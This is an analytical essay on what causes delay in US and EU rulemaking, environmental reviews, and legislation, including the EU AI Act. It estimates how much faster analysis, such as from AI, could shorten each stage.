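About 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal. OSHA does much of its research in that period. The courts require it to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that employers in each affected industry have the technology and money to comply. Some of this research is desk work, but a lot of it depends on other people. Staff and contractors visit worksites to watch how workers use a chemical or to sample the air all day, and they generally need the employer's permission. Designing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. If a standard would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months.

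Even if all 54 months were analysis and AI cut them to nothing, the remaining 39 months would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 2.4. Faster work on the comments and hearing testimony that follow the proposal could raise that figure, while the time needed for site visits and panels would lower it.

When GAO asked officials and outside experts why OSHA standards took so long, they most often named procedural requirements added since 1980, shifting priorities, and strict court review. OSHA must support its standards with "substantial evidence," a tougher test than most agencies face, and officials said this forced them to do more research. The head of OSHA typically serves about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes, and new appointees tend to change the agency's priorities.

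OSHA's ergonomics standard, meant to prevent injuries from strain and repetitive work, shows how much a change in priorities can speed up a rule. For most of the 1990s, OSHA did not propose the standard. Then it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office, half of its economists and seven or eight lawyers to the work. A typical standard gets a team of about five. OSHA issued the final rule within a year of proposing it. The added labor evidently sped up the rule, but only after the agency's leaders had decided that they wanted it. Other standards lost their staff in the meantime, and Congress soon struck down the ergonomics rule.

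Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. These took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. A deadline doesn't give an agency more analysts, although managers may move some from other work, so this result suggests that priorities account for a good part of the delay. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine and may have picked rules that were already well advanced. For example, OSHA met a six-month deadline from Congress to revise a standard on needle injuries, but it had started work before the law passed.

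Health standards took an average of six years and four months, compared with eight and a half years for safety standards. Yet several experts told GAO that health standards, which deal with hazards such as toxic chemicals, are harder to produce. If analysis caused most of the delay, the technically harder standards should have taken longer. Deadlines may explain part of the gap, because six of the 23 health standards had one, compared with three of the 35 safety standards.

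The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, a pattern GAO could not explain. Added procedural requirements could account for the rise but not easily for the fall, since most of them stayed in force. But the average for the 2000s covers only ten standards, so a few unusual cases could have moved it.

In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out OSHA's fastest standard, which took 15 months and set exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. The court ruled that OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels and that each new limit was feasible. Labor Department officials said the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again. OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, but within six months the agency must replace it with a permanent one, which requires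 the usual evidence. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Courts suspended or overturned at least part of five, and OSHA had issued no more by the time of GAO's report.

OSHA officials thought that help with risk assessments from the government's occupational health research institute could shorten the process of setting a standard by several months. That is useful, but small for a process that takes almost eight years.

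### Review at the White House

White House review by OIRA is one plausible cause of late rules. In 2013 Curtis Copeland studied the pace of these reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that works to improve government procedure. Reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, according to Claims Journal's report on the study, *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013). The number of reviews that exceeded OIRA's 90-day limit rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

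Copeland interviewed 14 people at 11 departments and agencies whose rules had been delayed. Several senior employees said reviews slowed because the White House worried about costly or controversial rules coming out before the November 2012 election. Their agencies had instructions to hold such rules back unless they were absolutely necessary (because of a court deadline, for example) or demonstrably uncontroversial. One employee said that even types of rules that had never been controversial sat at OIRA for weeks. A White House spokeswoman replied that complex rules with large effects take time to get right.

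The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* lists other causes the interviewees named: growing demands from OIRA staff for information and economic analysis, a broader reading of which rules count as significant, comments from other departments, and a smaller OIRA staff. Some thought OIRA did not treat the 90-day limit as a priority, since it could ask the agency to request an extension and nothing happened if a review ran late.

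The interviews support the election explanation, but 14 people from agencies with delayed rules are not a representative sample, and they were describing an office that had power over their work. The average review time was highest in early 2013, after the election. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) explains that OIRA's statistics count a review only when it ends, so the average can rise because the office is finally clearing old files. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the number of rules waiting more than a year fell from 38 to 21. If the White House had been holding rules back because of the election, one would expect a surge of old rules to clear review afterward.

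As of March 2014, fourteen rules had been under review for more than two years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center took the length of the delays, rather than anything in the files, as a sign of conflicts with the president's policy that were hard to resolve. Still, a shortage of staff to read the rules seems an unlikely explanation for a two-year wait when most reviews took a few months.

More recent reviews typically last about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute's annual survey of federal regulation. That is also longer than the old average, and close to the 2012 average that prompted complaints. The survey's chapter *A note on rule reviews at OMB* counts 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024. Crews adds that reviews were faster from 1991 to 1993, even though there were considerably more rules, so a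 heavier workload doesn't always mean slower reviews. But the earlier files were probably simpler, because a 1993 executive order later narrowed OIRA's attention to significant rules.

OIRA's formal review takes up a small part of the time needed to make an economically significant rule. Legal Planet compared average review times with the average length of rulemaking in five years between 2002 and 2012, and found that the review took between 3% and 9% of the time, with an average of 5.8%. In 2012 the share was 8%, among the highest of the five years. By Amdahl's law, abolishing a review that takes 5.8% of the time would make the whole process about 1.06 times as fast.

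OIRA may also delay rules outside its formal review. Copeland's interviewees described informal reviews before an agency submits its draft, and the Center for Effective Government notes that these can last for months or years. Agencies may also spend extra time preparing analyses that they expect OIRA to demand. Legal Planet found no data on either source of delay.

### Whether procedure slows rules down

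Many scholars of administrative law believe that rulemaking has "ossified." They argue that agencies once made rules fairly easily, but that from the mid-1970s the courts, the White House and Congress added so many requirements that agencies became slow or stopped trying. Most of the support for this view came from case studies, which can misidentify the cause of a delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that White House review may seem to be holding up a rule when the real cause is uncertainty about the policy or a dispute inside the agency. Researchers have to compare many rules to tell these causes apart.

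In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected all the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before and after the supposed change. The department's yearly output of proposed and final rules rose by more than 50% in the later period, and the share of proposals it completed barely changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. If the thesis were right, the department should have produced fewer rules and abandoned more of its proposals. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak, and that agencies could still issue rules relatively quickly.

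*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, an earlier study by the same researchers, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints may speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. A 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, described in The Regulatory Review, found almost no association between White House review and how long a rule took.

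These results are evidence against the idea that procedure slows every rule, but they are less informative about the slowest rules. Much of the growth at Interior came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, whose output rose by more than 170% after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it responsible for deciding which species to protect. We may not be able to infer much about a single contested safety standard from a long series of similar decisions about species. The number of completed rules also measures how much agencies produce, not how long each rule takes.

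The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The Interior data begin when a proposal is published, but OSHA standards spent more than half their time in the stage before that. If new procedures lead an agency to do more work before it proposes a rule, data that begin with the proposal will not include the added time. They will also leave out any rules the agency abandoned before proposing them, a possibility that Yackee and Yackee acknowledge they could not test.

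Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that nothing in the study contradicts the thesis. Pierce proposed judging speed by the deadlines that Congress writes into law, which agencies rarely meet. The missed deadlines are good evidence that rules arrive later than Congress wanted, but they don't show whether the cause is procedure, a shortage of staff or unrealistic deadlines.

The Interior data also suggest that resources may affect how many rules an agency makes. The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service spent less and made fewer rules, while the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management spent more and made more. But congressional attention tended to rise and fall with spending, so the agencies with growing budgets may simply have had more rules to write.

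### Environmental reviews in the national forests

Permits suit this kind of research better than rules because agencies issue so many of them. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they take actions such as approving a mine or thinning a forest. A routine project can qualify for a categorical exclusion, which requires little analysis. If a project's effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment. If they are significant, it writes an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives and goes through public comment.

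The US Forest Service records all three kinds of review in a database, which two studies have analyzed. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) examined 33,976 decisions from 2005 to 2018 and found a median time of 131 days. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) examined 41,194 decisions from 2004 to 2020 and found that times varied widely within each kind of review.

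| Type of review | Share of decisions | Fastest 10% took at most | Median | Slowest 10% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 81.2% | 30 days | 112 days | 481 days |
| Environmental assessment | 16.7% | 133 days | 445 days | 1,306 days |
| Environmental impact statement | 2.1% | 395 days | 1,007 days | 2,415 days |

Reviews that require more analysis generally take longer, as we would expect if cognitive labor were the binding constraint. But the ranges overlap a great deal. A quarter of the categorical exclusions took 245 days or longer, while a quarter of the assessments, which require more work, took 235 days or less. Moving a project into a lighter review therefore doesn't guarantee a faster decision.

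Ruple and colleagues tried to predict how long a review would take from its type, the activities involved, the region and the year the project began. Together these factors explained only 25% of the variation. To look for other causes, they used government audits and earlier research to examine three slow activities (land exchanges, oil projects and forest planning). The causes they found included too few staff, missing expertise, unstable funding and the requirements of other laws. Some oil projects may have been slow because the companies had business reasons to wait. The statistical model did not measure these causes, so its results don't show how much each one contributed.

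NEPA itself may cause less delay than its critics believe. Ruple and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which only some of the rules designating habitat for endangered species had to go through a NEPA review. Those rules were finished an average of 93 days sooner than the others, possibly because agencies use the review to coordinate studies that other laws require.

Fleischman and colleagues suggest that a shortage of money and staff is the main barrier to faster processing. They base this on the Forest Service's own account and did not test it themselves. Firefighting's share of the agency's funding rose from 17% in 1995 to 51% in 2014. In 2011 the agency had one employee with the expertise to inspect and manage 967 leases for communication towers.

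The shortage seems to have reduced the number of reviews more than it slowed each one. The Forest Service started 2,716 categorical exclusions in 2005 and 1,218 in 2018. New environmental assessments fell from 614 in 2009 to 153 in 2018. Over roughly the same period, the median time for a categorical exclusion stayed fairly steady, although assessments became slower. An agency short of specialists may protect its timetable by starting fewer projects, and average review times leave out the projects it never starts.

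AI could replace only some of the missing labor. A specialist's reading and writing are cognitive work, but Fleischman and colleagues point out that a timber sale also requires people to measure the trees and survey the site for rare species.

Local offices also work at very different speeds under the same law. The Black Hills National Forest completed 24 impact statements, more than any other forest, and averaged 1.6 years for each. Six forests that completed only a few averaged more than six years. The Black Hills staff may have been faster because they had more practice, because they had simpler projects and fewer opponents, or because they consulted the public less, but the data don't show which.

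### Lawsuits are rare but slow

Critics of NEPA often blame lawsuits for delay, its defenders reply that lawsuits are rare, and both have good figures. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) used White House data covering 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions. Nobody counts all the decisions, so they estimated the total from the average of 513 impact statements a year, assuming, as GAO did, that these make up about 1% of all reviews. If the true share were 2%, which is about what the Forest Service reports, the rate would be one in 225.

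Both figures understate the risk of a lawsuit for large projects. Fleischman and colleagues found lawsuits against fewer than 1% of all Forest Service decisions but 12% of the agency's environmental impact statements.

Projects that do end up in court can stay there for years. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group critical of NEPA lawsuits, covers more than 1,400 cases in *The Procedural Hangover*. The median project spent a year and seven months in legal proceedings, and 7% spent more than six years. Lawsuits added more than two years to the review process for forest management projects. Energy projects waited a median of three years between the agency's final approval and the last court decision.

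Lawsuits add little time to the average decision but a great deal to some of the largest, which helps to reconcile the two sides. By a rough calculation, a delay of 19 months for one decision in 450 averages about 1.3 days per decision. For a Forest Service impact statement, a 12% chance of losing two years averages about three months, on top of a median of almost three years. These figures probably overstate the direct effect, because work can sometimes continue during a case. Only 26% of the rulings in the Breakthrough Institute data made the agency revise or redo its analysis.

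The Smokey Project in northern California shows what can happen in a bad case. The Forest Service planned to treat about 7,000 acres to reduce wildfire risk. An environmental group sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had not properly considered the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a court agreed and stopped the project until the agency supplied more information. The same court accepted the new material in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. In 2020, before the main work could begin, the largest fire in California's history burned over the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the treatment would have helped.

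The case lasted 69 months. The additional analysis and the judge's consideration of it took at most 13 of them, from the order to stop to the court's approval. Faster work in 2017 could have saved only a few months. But the agency lost the first round because its original analysis was poor, so better work in 2012 might have saved some of the years in court.

### Sorting the causes

The documented delays fall into five groups, and faster analysis would affect them very differently.

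| Cause of delay | Documented examples | What faster analysis could do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | OSHA's feasibility studies for each industry; environmental impact statements | Shorten the desk work, but not site visits or field surveys |
| Queues for staff | Too few specialists at the Forest Service; reduced staffing at OIRA | Help a lot where the scarce staff mainly read, write or calculate |
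| Waiting on others | Employers who must let OSHA in; permit applicants who are slow to send information | Little, unless it reduces what the agency has to ask for |
| Political choice | Rules held back before the 2012 election; new OSHA leaders with new priorities | Little, unless it changes what leaders want |
| Courts | A median of 19 months in legal proceedings for challenged projects | Help indirectly, if stronger analysis prevents lawsuits or wins them |

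No study divides the total time among these five. The closest evidence is a survey that Ruple and colleagues cite, in which respondents at the Forest Service and the Departments of Defense and the Interior attributed delays to factors outside the NEPA process between 68% and 84% of the time. But those factors can include studies required by other environmental laws, which are also analysis, so the survey is better evidence of which law caused the delays than of what kind of work was slow.

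The groups also differ in how easily researchers can observe them. A court case has a filing date and a ruling, so its length is easy to measure, but a leader can set a draft aside without leaving any such record. OSHA, for example, can stop work on a standard without announcing it. Ranking the causes by documented months will therefore give too much weight to courts and formal reviews and too little to political choices.

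### Why the records cannot settle what causes delay

Officials often say that a decision was slow because it was complex, which can mean that the facts were hard to establish or that people disagreed about what to do. The two often go together. Projects that need an environmental impact statement tend to be large, with more effects to study and more people who object to them. Fleischman and colleagues cite a survey of Forest Service team leaders who said that the risk of controversy and lawsuits was the main reason for choosing a full statement over a shorter assessment, ahead of the project's likely effects. If they are right, conflict is part of the reason these statements take longer, even when staff spend all the extra time on research.

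Major rules take two and a half years on average, but more than four when the agency first publishes an advance notice asking for early comments, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen that Legal Planet cites. The notice may slow the rule down, or agencies may use it mainly for rules that were already going to be difficult, in which case dropping it would save little time.

Fear of lawsuits blurs the distinction further, because agencies respond to it with more analysis. Earlier research reviewed by Fleischman and colleagues found that Forest Service planners do detailed studies and make their plans less ambitious to avoid being sued. Several experts told GAO that losing in court had led OSHA to try to make its standards withstand future challenges, though OSHA officials disagreed. This extra analysis is cognitive labor, but agencies do it because of the courts. AI could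 speed it up, but courts could also make some of it unnecessary by deferring more to agencies.

It is also hard to tell how much of this defensive work is worth doing. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spend less time on their impact statements face more lawsuits. Thorough analysis may protect a decision, in which case a tool that did equally thorough work in less time would be valuable. But the difference in lawsuits might have little to do with the time spent on analysis, because the agencies also do different things. The Forest Service is relatively quick, and it manages land that loggers, hikers and conservationists all want to use. The Federal Highway Administration is slower than average and has a smaller share of the lawsuits than of the impact statements.

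Finally, these records measure calendar time, not working time. Categorical exclusions are designed to need little analysis, yet one in ten took the Forest Service 16 months or more. A delayed file may have been waiting for the only biologist in the office, for a company to send a map, or for a manager who did not want to approve the project. More analytical capacity could help a great deal with the first wait and hardly at all with the other two, but the database gives only start and end dates, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

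## Where the time goes in passing laws, including laws on AI

Agencies can make rules only under laws that a legislature has passed, and far fewer laws are passed than rules. In 2025 US agencies issued 2,441 regulations while Congress passed 68 laws, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Delay is in one way easier to study in legislatures than in permit offices, because legislators vote in public and parties publish manifestos. Political scientists can use these records to estimate how much the people who have to agree differ in their positions, and check whether decisions take longer when they differ more.

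### Why a fully informed legislature can still be stuck

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In his theory, the chance of change depends on the decision rules and on how far apart the veto players' positions are. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, applies this theory to the European Union and expects decisions to take longer when there are more veto players and when member states' positions are further apart.

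Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, illustrate this with a hypothetical council of seven governments at positions 1 to 7 on a left-right line. The line could represent how strict a safety law should be. Each government prefers whichever option is closer to its own position, and a new law needs five votes.

Suppose the existing law is at 3.5 and someone proposes moving it to 4. Governments 4, 5, 6 and 7 vote yes. Government 3 would have to cast the fifth vote, but it votes no because the existing law is half a unit from what it wants and the proposal is a full unit away. Governments 1 and 2 like the proposal even less. Nobody can loosen the law either, because only governments 1, 2 and 3 want that.

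Political scientists call the range of existing laws that nobody can change the gridlock interval. It widens as the rules demand more votes.

| Votes needed | Existing laws that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| Four of seven | Only a law at exactly 4 |
| Five of seven | Anything from 3 to 5 |
| Six of seven | Anything from 2 to 6 |
| All seven | Anything from 1 to 7 |

Better analysis would not unblock the proposal. The example already assumes that every government knows exactly what each option would do, and Government 3 still doesn't want the stricter law.

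Analysis can help if government 3 holds its position because of a factual mistake. Suppose a new accident study convinces it that the danger is greater than it thought, and it moves from 3 to 3.8. The proposal at 4 is now closer to its position than the existing law is, so the proposal passes. The same study would not change the outcome if it moved government 1 to 2 and left government 3 where it was. Trusted advice can therefore create political will, as Shulman argues, but only if it moves the member with the deciding vote toward the proposal.

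Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) uses similar reasoning to explain the US Congress. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the sixtieth senator is in the position of government 3. If the president vetoes a bill, the pivot is the member who would complete the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) explains that the theory implies it should not matter much which party controls a chamber, since the majority needs the pivot's vote either way. *Revolving Gridlock*, by Brady and Volden, describes a case in which Democrats could expect to have to weaken a bill until it had enough support to override a veto by the first President Bush. The book also discusses legislators' uncertainty about what a policy will do, which is the part of the problem that better analysis could reduce.

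These models don't include time. In the seven-government example, policy changes at once or never. Schulz and König therefore assume that a wider gridlock interval makes decisions slower. This is reasonable, because real governments that are one vote short offer the holdout a payment, a concession on another law, or a promise for the future, and such deals take time to arrange. But the assumption still needs testing against the dates of actual decisions.

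### Deadlock in Congress

The number of laws Congress passes is a poor measure of gridlock, because a Congress that passes few laws may have had little to do. Binder therefore reconstructed the agenda from unsigned *New York Times* editorials published from 1947 to 2012. She listed every issue they raised for Congress and treated an issue as salient if at least four editorials raised it during a two-year Congress. The deadlock rate is the share of these issues on which Congress and the president did not act.

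Deadlock on salient issues has risen over the decades. In 2011 and 2012 Congress deadlocked on 71% of them, roughly level with the previous record, set in 1999 and 2000. Binder thinks the 71% is too low, because she counted some weak compromises as successes. For example, Congress traditionally funded highways for several years at a time, but in 2012 it agreed on only two years of funding and postponed dealing with the highway fund's solvency.

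Eight of the 35 salient issues before Congress in 2001 and 2002 came from the attacks of September 11, and Congress acted on all eight. It deadlocked on almost half of the other 27. The same legislators and staff handled both groups under the same rules, so a general shortage of analysts can't explain the difference. Congress may have moved staff to the urgent bills, but if it did, that was because its members had agreed that those bills mattered.

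An earlier analysis, Brookings' *Going Nowhere*, estimated how much various political conditions affected the deadlock rate between 1951 and 1996. For each condition except divided government, it compared the rate when the condition was unusually low with the rate when it was unusually high.

| Change in conditions | Estimated change in deadlock |
|---|---|
| House and Senate move from close together to far apart on policy | 13 points higher |
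| Different parties control Congress and the presidency | 8 points higher |
| Filibuster threats go from none to frequent | 6 points higher |
| Centrists grow from 19% to 34% of members | 10 points lower |

Binder's longer series confirms that disagreement between the two chambers and polarization both matter. The effect of divided government became weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. One reason is that Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2003 and 2004 and still left 60% of the salient issues unresolved, compared with an average of 40% under unified control. Research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* also finds a small effect, with divided government reducing the number of landmark laws by only a few per term.

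The same discussion covers US states, where divided government makes late budgets more likely. Some states are late almost every year, while others that face disastrous consequences for missing the deadline finish on time. All of them do much the same calculations, so the difference suggests that legislators can often finish sooner when delay hurts them enough.

None of this measures analytical capacity, so a shortage of analysis could also be a cause. The estimates depend on how one measures legislators' preferences, although Binder reports that polarization raises deadlock under both measures she tried. The deadlock rate measures whether Congress acted within two years, not how many months a law took. Still, an immigration bill does not obviously need more research because the views of the House and Senate have diverged, so the rise in deadlock when they diverge is good evidence that lack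 of consent holds up a large share of important legislation.

### Bills that governments hold back

In much of Europe, several parties govern together, and some of the delay occurs before a bill reaches parliament. *The Government Agenda in Parliamentary Democracies* (Martin, 2004) examined the timing and content of more than 800 government bills in four European democracies. Coalitions tended to give priority to issues that appealed to all the partners and to postpone the others. Ministers also seem to learn from experience, as those whose earlier bills went through long scrutiny in parliament tend to introduce their next ones later in the term.

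Officials may stay busy with a bill for as long as it is postponed. A record of their working hours would then make analysis look like the cause of the delay, even though a finished draft would still have had to wait until the coalition was ready for it.

National elections can cause similar delays in the EU, where ministers from the member states adopt some laws by majority vote and others only unanimously. In 2013, the EU postponed negotiations on emission limits for cars shortly before a German election, and it adopted the limits soon after Chancellor Merkel's reelection. To test for a general pattern, *Negotiating under political uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier, 2019) compares the 60 days before national elections with other periods, using 14,396 EU proposals from 1976 to 2006. It counts an election as close if the two largest parties finished within five percentage points of each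 other.

Kleine and Minaudier found that the EU was significantly less likely to adopt a pending proposal before a national election. The drop was greatest before close elections in the largest member states, and under some conditions it exceeded the effect of requiring unanimity instead of a majority. They argue that this happens because a government in a tight race avoids taking positions in Brussels that might contradict what it is telling voters at home.

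This is some of the best evidence that political will affects speed, because the date of a German election has almost nothing to do with how hard a proposal is to analyze. Campaigning leaves politicians less time for other work, but Kleine and Minaudier doubt that this matters much in the EU, where officials do most of the negotiating. They also accounted for how little gets done in Brussels in August, just before many of these elections. But the effect is temporary. Most EU proposals eventually become law, so an election may delay a law by a few months but can't explain why some take three years.

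### How long EU laws take

The EU makes most of its laws by the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must then agree on the same version in up to three rounds, called readings.

Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025), in *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, timed 968 proposals that the Council decided on between 2010 and 2021 and that became law. They took an average of 586 days from the Commission's proposal to the final signatures. About 85% passed at first reading, after an average of 502 days, while those that needed a second reading took 1,055. Directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law, took 759 days, compared with 555 for regulations, which apply directly. The European Parliamentary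 Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives similar figures for the 2019–2024 term, with 17 months for first-reading agreements and 39 months for second-reading ones.

The average of 19 months is shorter than the two and a half years that a major US rule takes, but it counts only the time after the Commission publishes a proposal. By then, its staff have already studied the problem and drafted a text. Studies that start with the proposal leave out much of the analysis, as do the records of the US Interior Department's rules, so they can't show how much of the whole process is cognitive labor.

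The EU also asks advisory bodies for opinions on many proposals. Laws took 440 days on average when none of these bodies gave an opinion and 993 days when four did. Writing an opinion is cognitive labor, and AI could make it faster. But which bodies give an opinion depends on the proposal's subject, and a proposal that concerns the central bank, the auditors and the regions is likely to be contentious anyway.

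### Voting rules and disagreement

Schulz and König tried to separate the causes of delay in an earlier period. They followed 5,183 proposals for binding law that the Commission made between 1984 and 1994, including those still undecided at the end of 1995. The median wait was 156 days, but one proposal on tax exemptions was pending for almost ten years.

The voting rule made the largest difference. Proposals that needed unanimity took about 4.8 times as long as those that needed only a qualified majority, a threshold well above half the votes. Giving the Parliament a formal role made decisions take almost four times as long. Proposals outside the EU's internal market took nearly three times as long as those within it. Schulz and König attribute this difference to broader agreement among governments about the benefits of a common market.

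These results come close to a test that relaxes one factor and holds the others fixed. A 1987 treaty reform let ministers decide more subjects by majority vote, so laws on those subjects needed agreement from fewer ministers but were no easier to draft. If analysis had been the main obstacle, the reform should have had little effect.

There are several reasons to be careful with the exact figures. Governments tend to require unanimity on sensitive subjects, such as foreign policy and policing, and controlling for broad policy categories can't fully correct for this. Among proposals that had already waited more than 300 days, those under majority voting were no more likely to pass soon than those under unanimity. The median wait also rose from around 110 days for proposals from the mid-1980s to 392 days for those from 1993, even though majority voting had become more common. Schulz and König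 could not explain a significant part of the increase.

The Parliament's effect is also hard to interpret, because giving it a role added both another body that had to consent and more procedural steps. König's later study of 9,131 proposals up to 1999 found that the Parliament's participation slowed decisions only modestly.

That study also measured disagreement more directly. König used the manifestos of the parties in each national government to place the governments on several policy scales, then took the distance between the two most extreme governments. Decisions on agriculture, trade and internal market policy were slower when this distance was greater. For common rules, the fourth area, the estimates were either insignificant or pointed the other way. The measure is crude, since a government's position on the internal market, for instance, comes partly from how often its parties praised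 free enterprise and decentralization.

In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub criticizes four earlier studies of EU decision speed for serious methodological problems. But Golub's own analysis of the most important types of legislation agrees with them on the main points: majority voting made decisions faster, while a stronger Parliament and extreme disagreement made them slower. There is more disagreement about enlargement. Golub finds that it sped decisions up, while König expected it to slow them down if the new members had very different views.

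### Whether complicated laws take longer

If analysis were the binding constraint, the most complicated proposals should take the longest. Hurka and Haag (2019) tested this in *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU*, using three measures of complexity and controlling for the political and institutional factors that earlier studies had identified.

Length had the largest effect. Proposals with many paragraphs, subparagraphs and points took considerably longer, and the difference peaked after about two years. This is the clearest sign in the EU data that sheer workload slows legislation. But Hurka and Haag note that a longer text also gives negotiators more to bargain over, and their data can't separate the effect of extra reading from that of extra bargaining.

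The second measure was the variety of words in a proposal, since more variety should make the text harder to understand. Proposals with difficult language were slower at first, but after about two years the pattern reversed and simply worded proposals became harder to finish. Many of these were simple because they repeated a phrase giving the Commission power to fill in the details later. Such a text is easy to read, but the Parliament and the governments may fight over how much power to give the Commission.

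The third measure was how many connections a proposal had, both among its own parts and with existing EU law. The number of connections had a much smaller effect than length, and only late in the process. Language models should be able to work through cross-references much faster, but even doing this instantly would probably not save much time.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Some political scientists think a cognitive shortage does delay government action, but they mean a shortage of attention more than of analysis. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that leaders can consider only a few problems at a time. Any other problem may grow for years while policy stays the same, until it becomes too serious to ignore and the government makes a large change all at once.

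Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, looked for evidence of this in the sizes of policy changes. They expected two kinds of friction to produce long periods of little change and sudden large changes. Cognitive friction is what keeps people from noticing information and acting on it. Institutional friction comes from what it takes to make a decision, such as winning over a second chamber or finding 60 votes in the Senate.

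A government without friction would respond to each problem in proportion to its size. Since many unrelated signals push policy up or down in any year, the changes should then roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction produces too many tiny changes and too many huge ones. A statistic called kurtosis captures this:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ / (variance of the changes)²

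A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a problem requires spending to rise by one unit every year, but the government does nothing for nine years and adds ten units in the tenth, the annual changes have a mean of 1, a variance of 9, and a kurtosis of about 8.

Jones and colleagues compared 15 sets of data, including US budgets, several stages of policymaking, election results and stock prices. All of them had more tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal distribution would have. Stock trades don't need a legislature's consent, so the jumps in stock prices suggest that cognitive friction matters even where institutional friction is low. But the pattern of tiny and huge changes was stronger where decisions were harder to make, and it was strongest in budgets. Research on other democracies has found the same tendency, with jumps more common in later stages of the policy process than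 in earlier ones.

The jumps grow as a proposal moves from discussion to law, which suggests that institutions add friction of their own. Limited attention alone does not obviously explain the growth, because similar people with similar limits are involved throughout. *Measuring the Stasis* has a related finding about political parties. In the federal budget and US laws, greater polarization goes with longer quiet periods and fewer jumps.

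This method is indirect because it infers causes from the shape of a distribution. A sudden change in policy may be a sensible response to a sudden change in the world, and the later stages of lawmaking may require more attention as well as more votes. Kurtosis also does not measure how many months each kind of friction adds.

Binder's data are some independent evidence that attention matters. Congress failed to act on about 54% of the issues the *Times* mentioned only once in two years, and 43% of those it mentioned five times or more. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and newspapers may write more about bills likely to pass. But the less prominent issues had few champions or critics, and many may have stalled because nobody with influence took them up.

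AI might help most at this early stage, by monitoring thousands of problems and warning when one is getting worse. It is less certain that anyone would act on the warnings, because a legislature has limited days for debate and its leaders would still have to choose which warnings to take up.

### Recent laws on AI

Laws on AI show individual pauses instead of averages. They are not a representative sample, because people know about the ones that passed or failed publicly. The reason a politician gives for a delay also may not be the real one.

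The EU's AI Act took 1,149 days from proposal to signature, more than twice the average for a law that passes at first reading.

| Stage | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (April 21, 2021) to the Parliament's position (June 14, 2023) | 784 | The Council and the Parliament worked out their positions separately |
| Start of negotiations to political agreement (December 9, 2023) | 178 | They bargained over a common text |
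| Agreement to signature (June 13, 2024) | 187 | Lawyers and translators finished the text, and both institutions voted |

Some of the delay in the first stage had little to do with the law's content. The Parliament took until December 2021 to settle a dispute over which of its committees would lead. Analysis mattered more a year later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the governments had almost finished their common position, and legislators had to work out rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

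Disagreement was the main obstacle in the second stage. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the most general models, and the talks nearly broke down. AI could help most in the last stage, since checking and translating a long legal text is mostly cognitive labor. But even if that stage, including the votes, had taken no time instead of 187 days, the whole process would have been only 1.2 times as fast.

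Most of the wait after the law passed was scheduled in advance. The act gave companies until August 2026 to meet its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies needed technical standards explaining how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organizations to deliver them by April 2025, but the organizations missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements by up to 16 months for most high-risk uses, citing the missing standards as a main reason.

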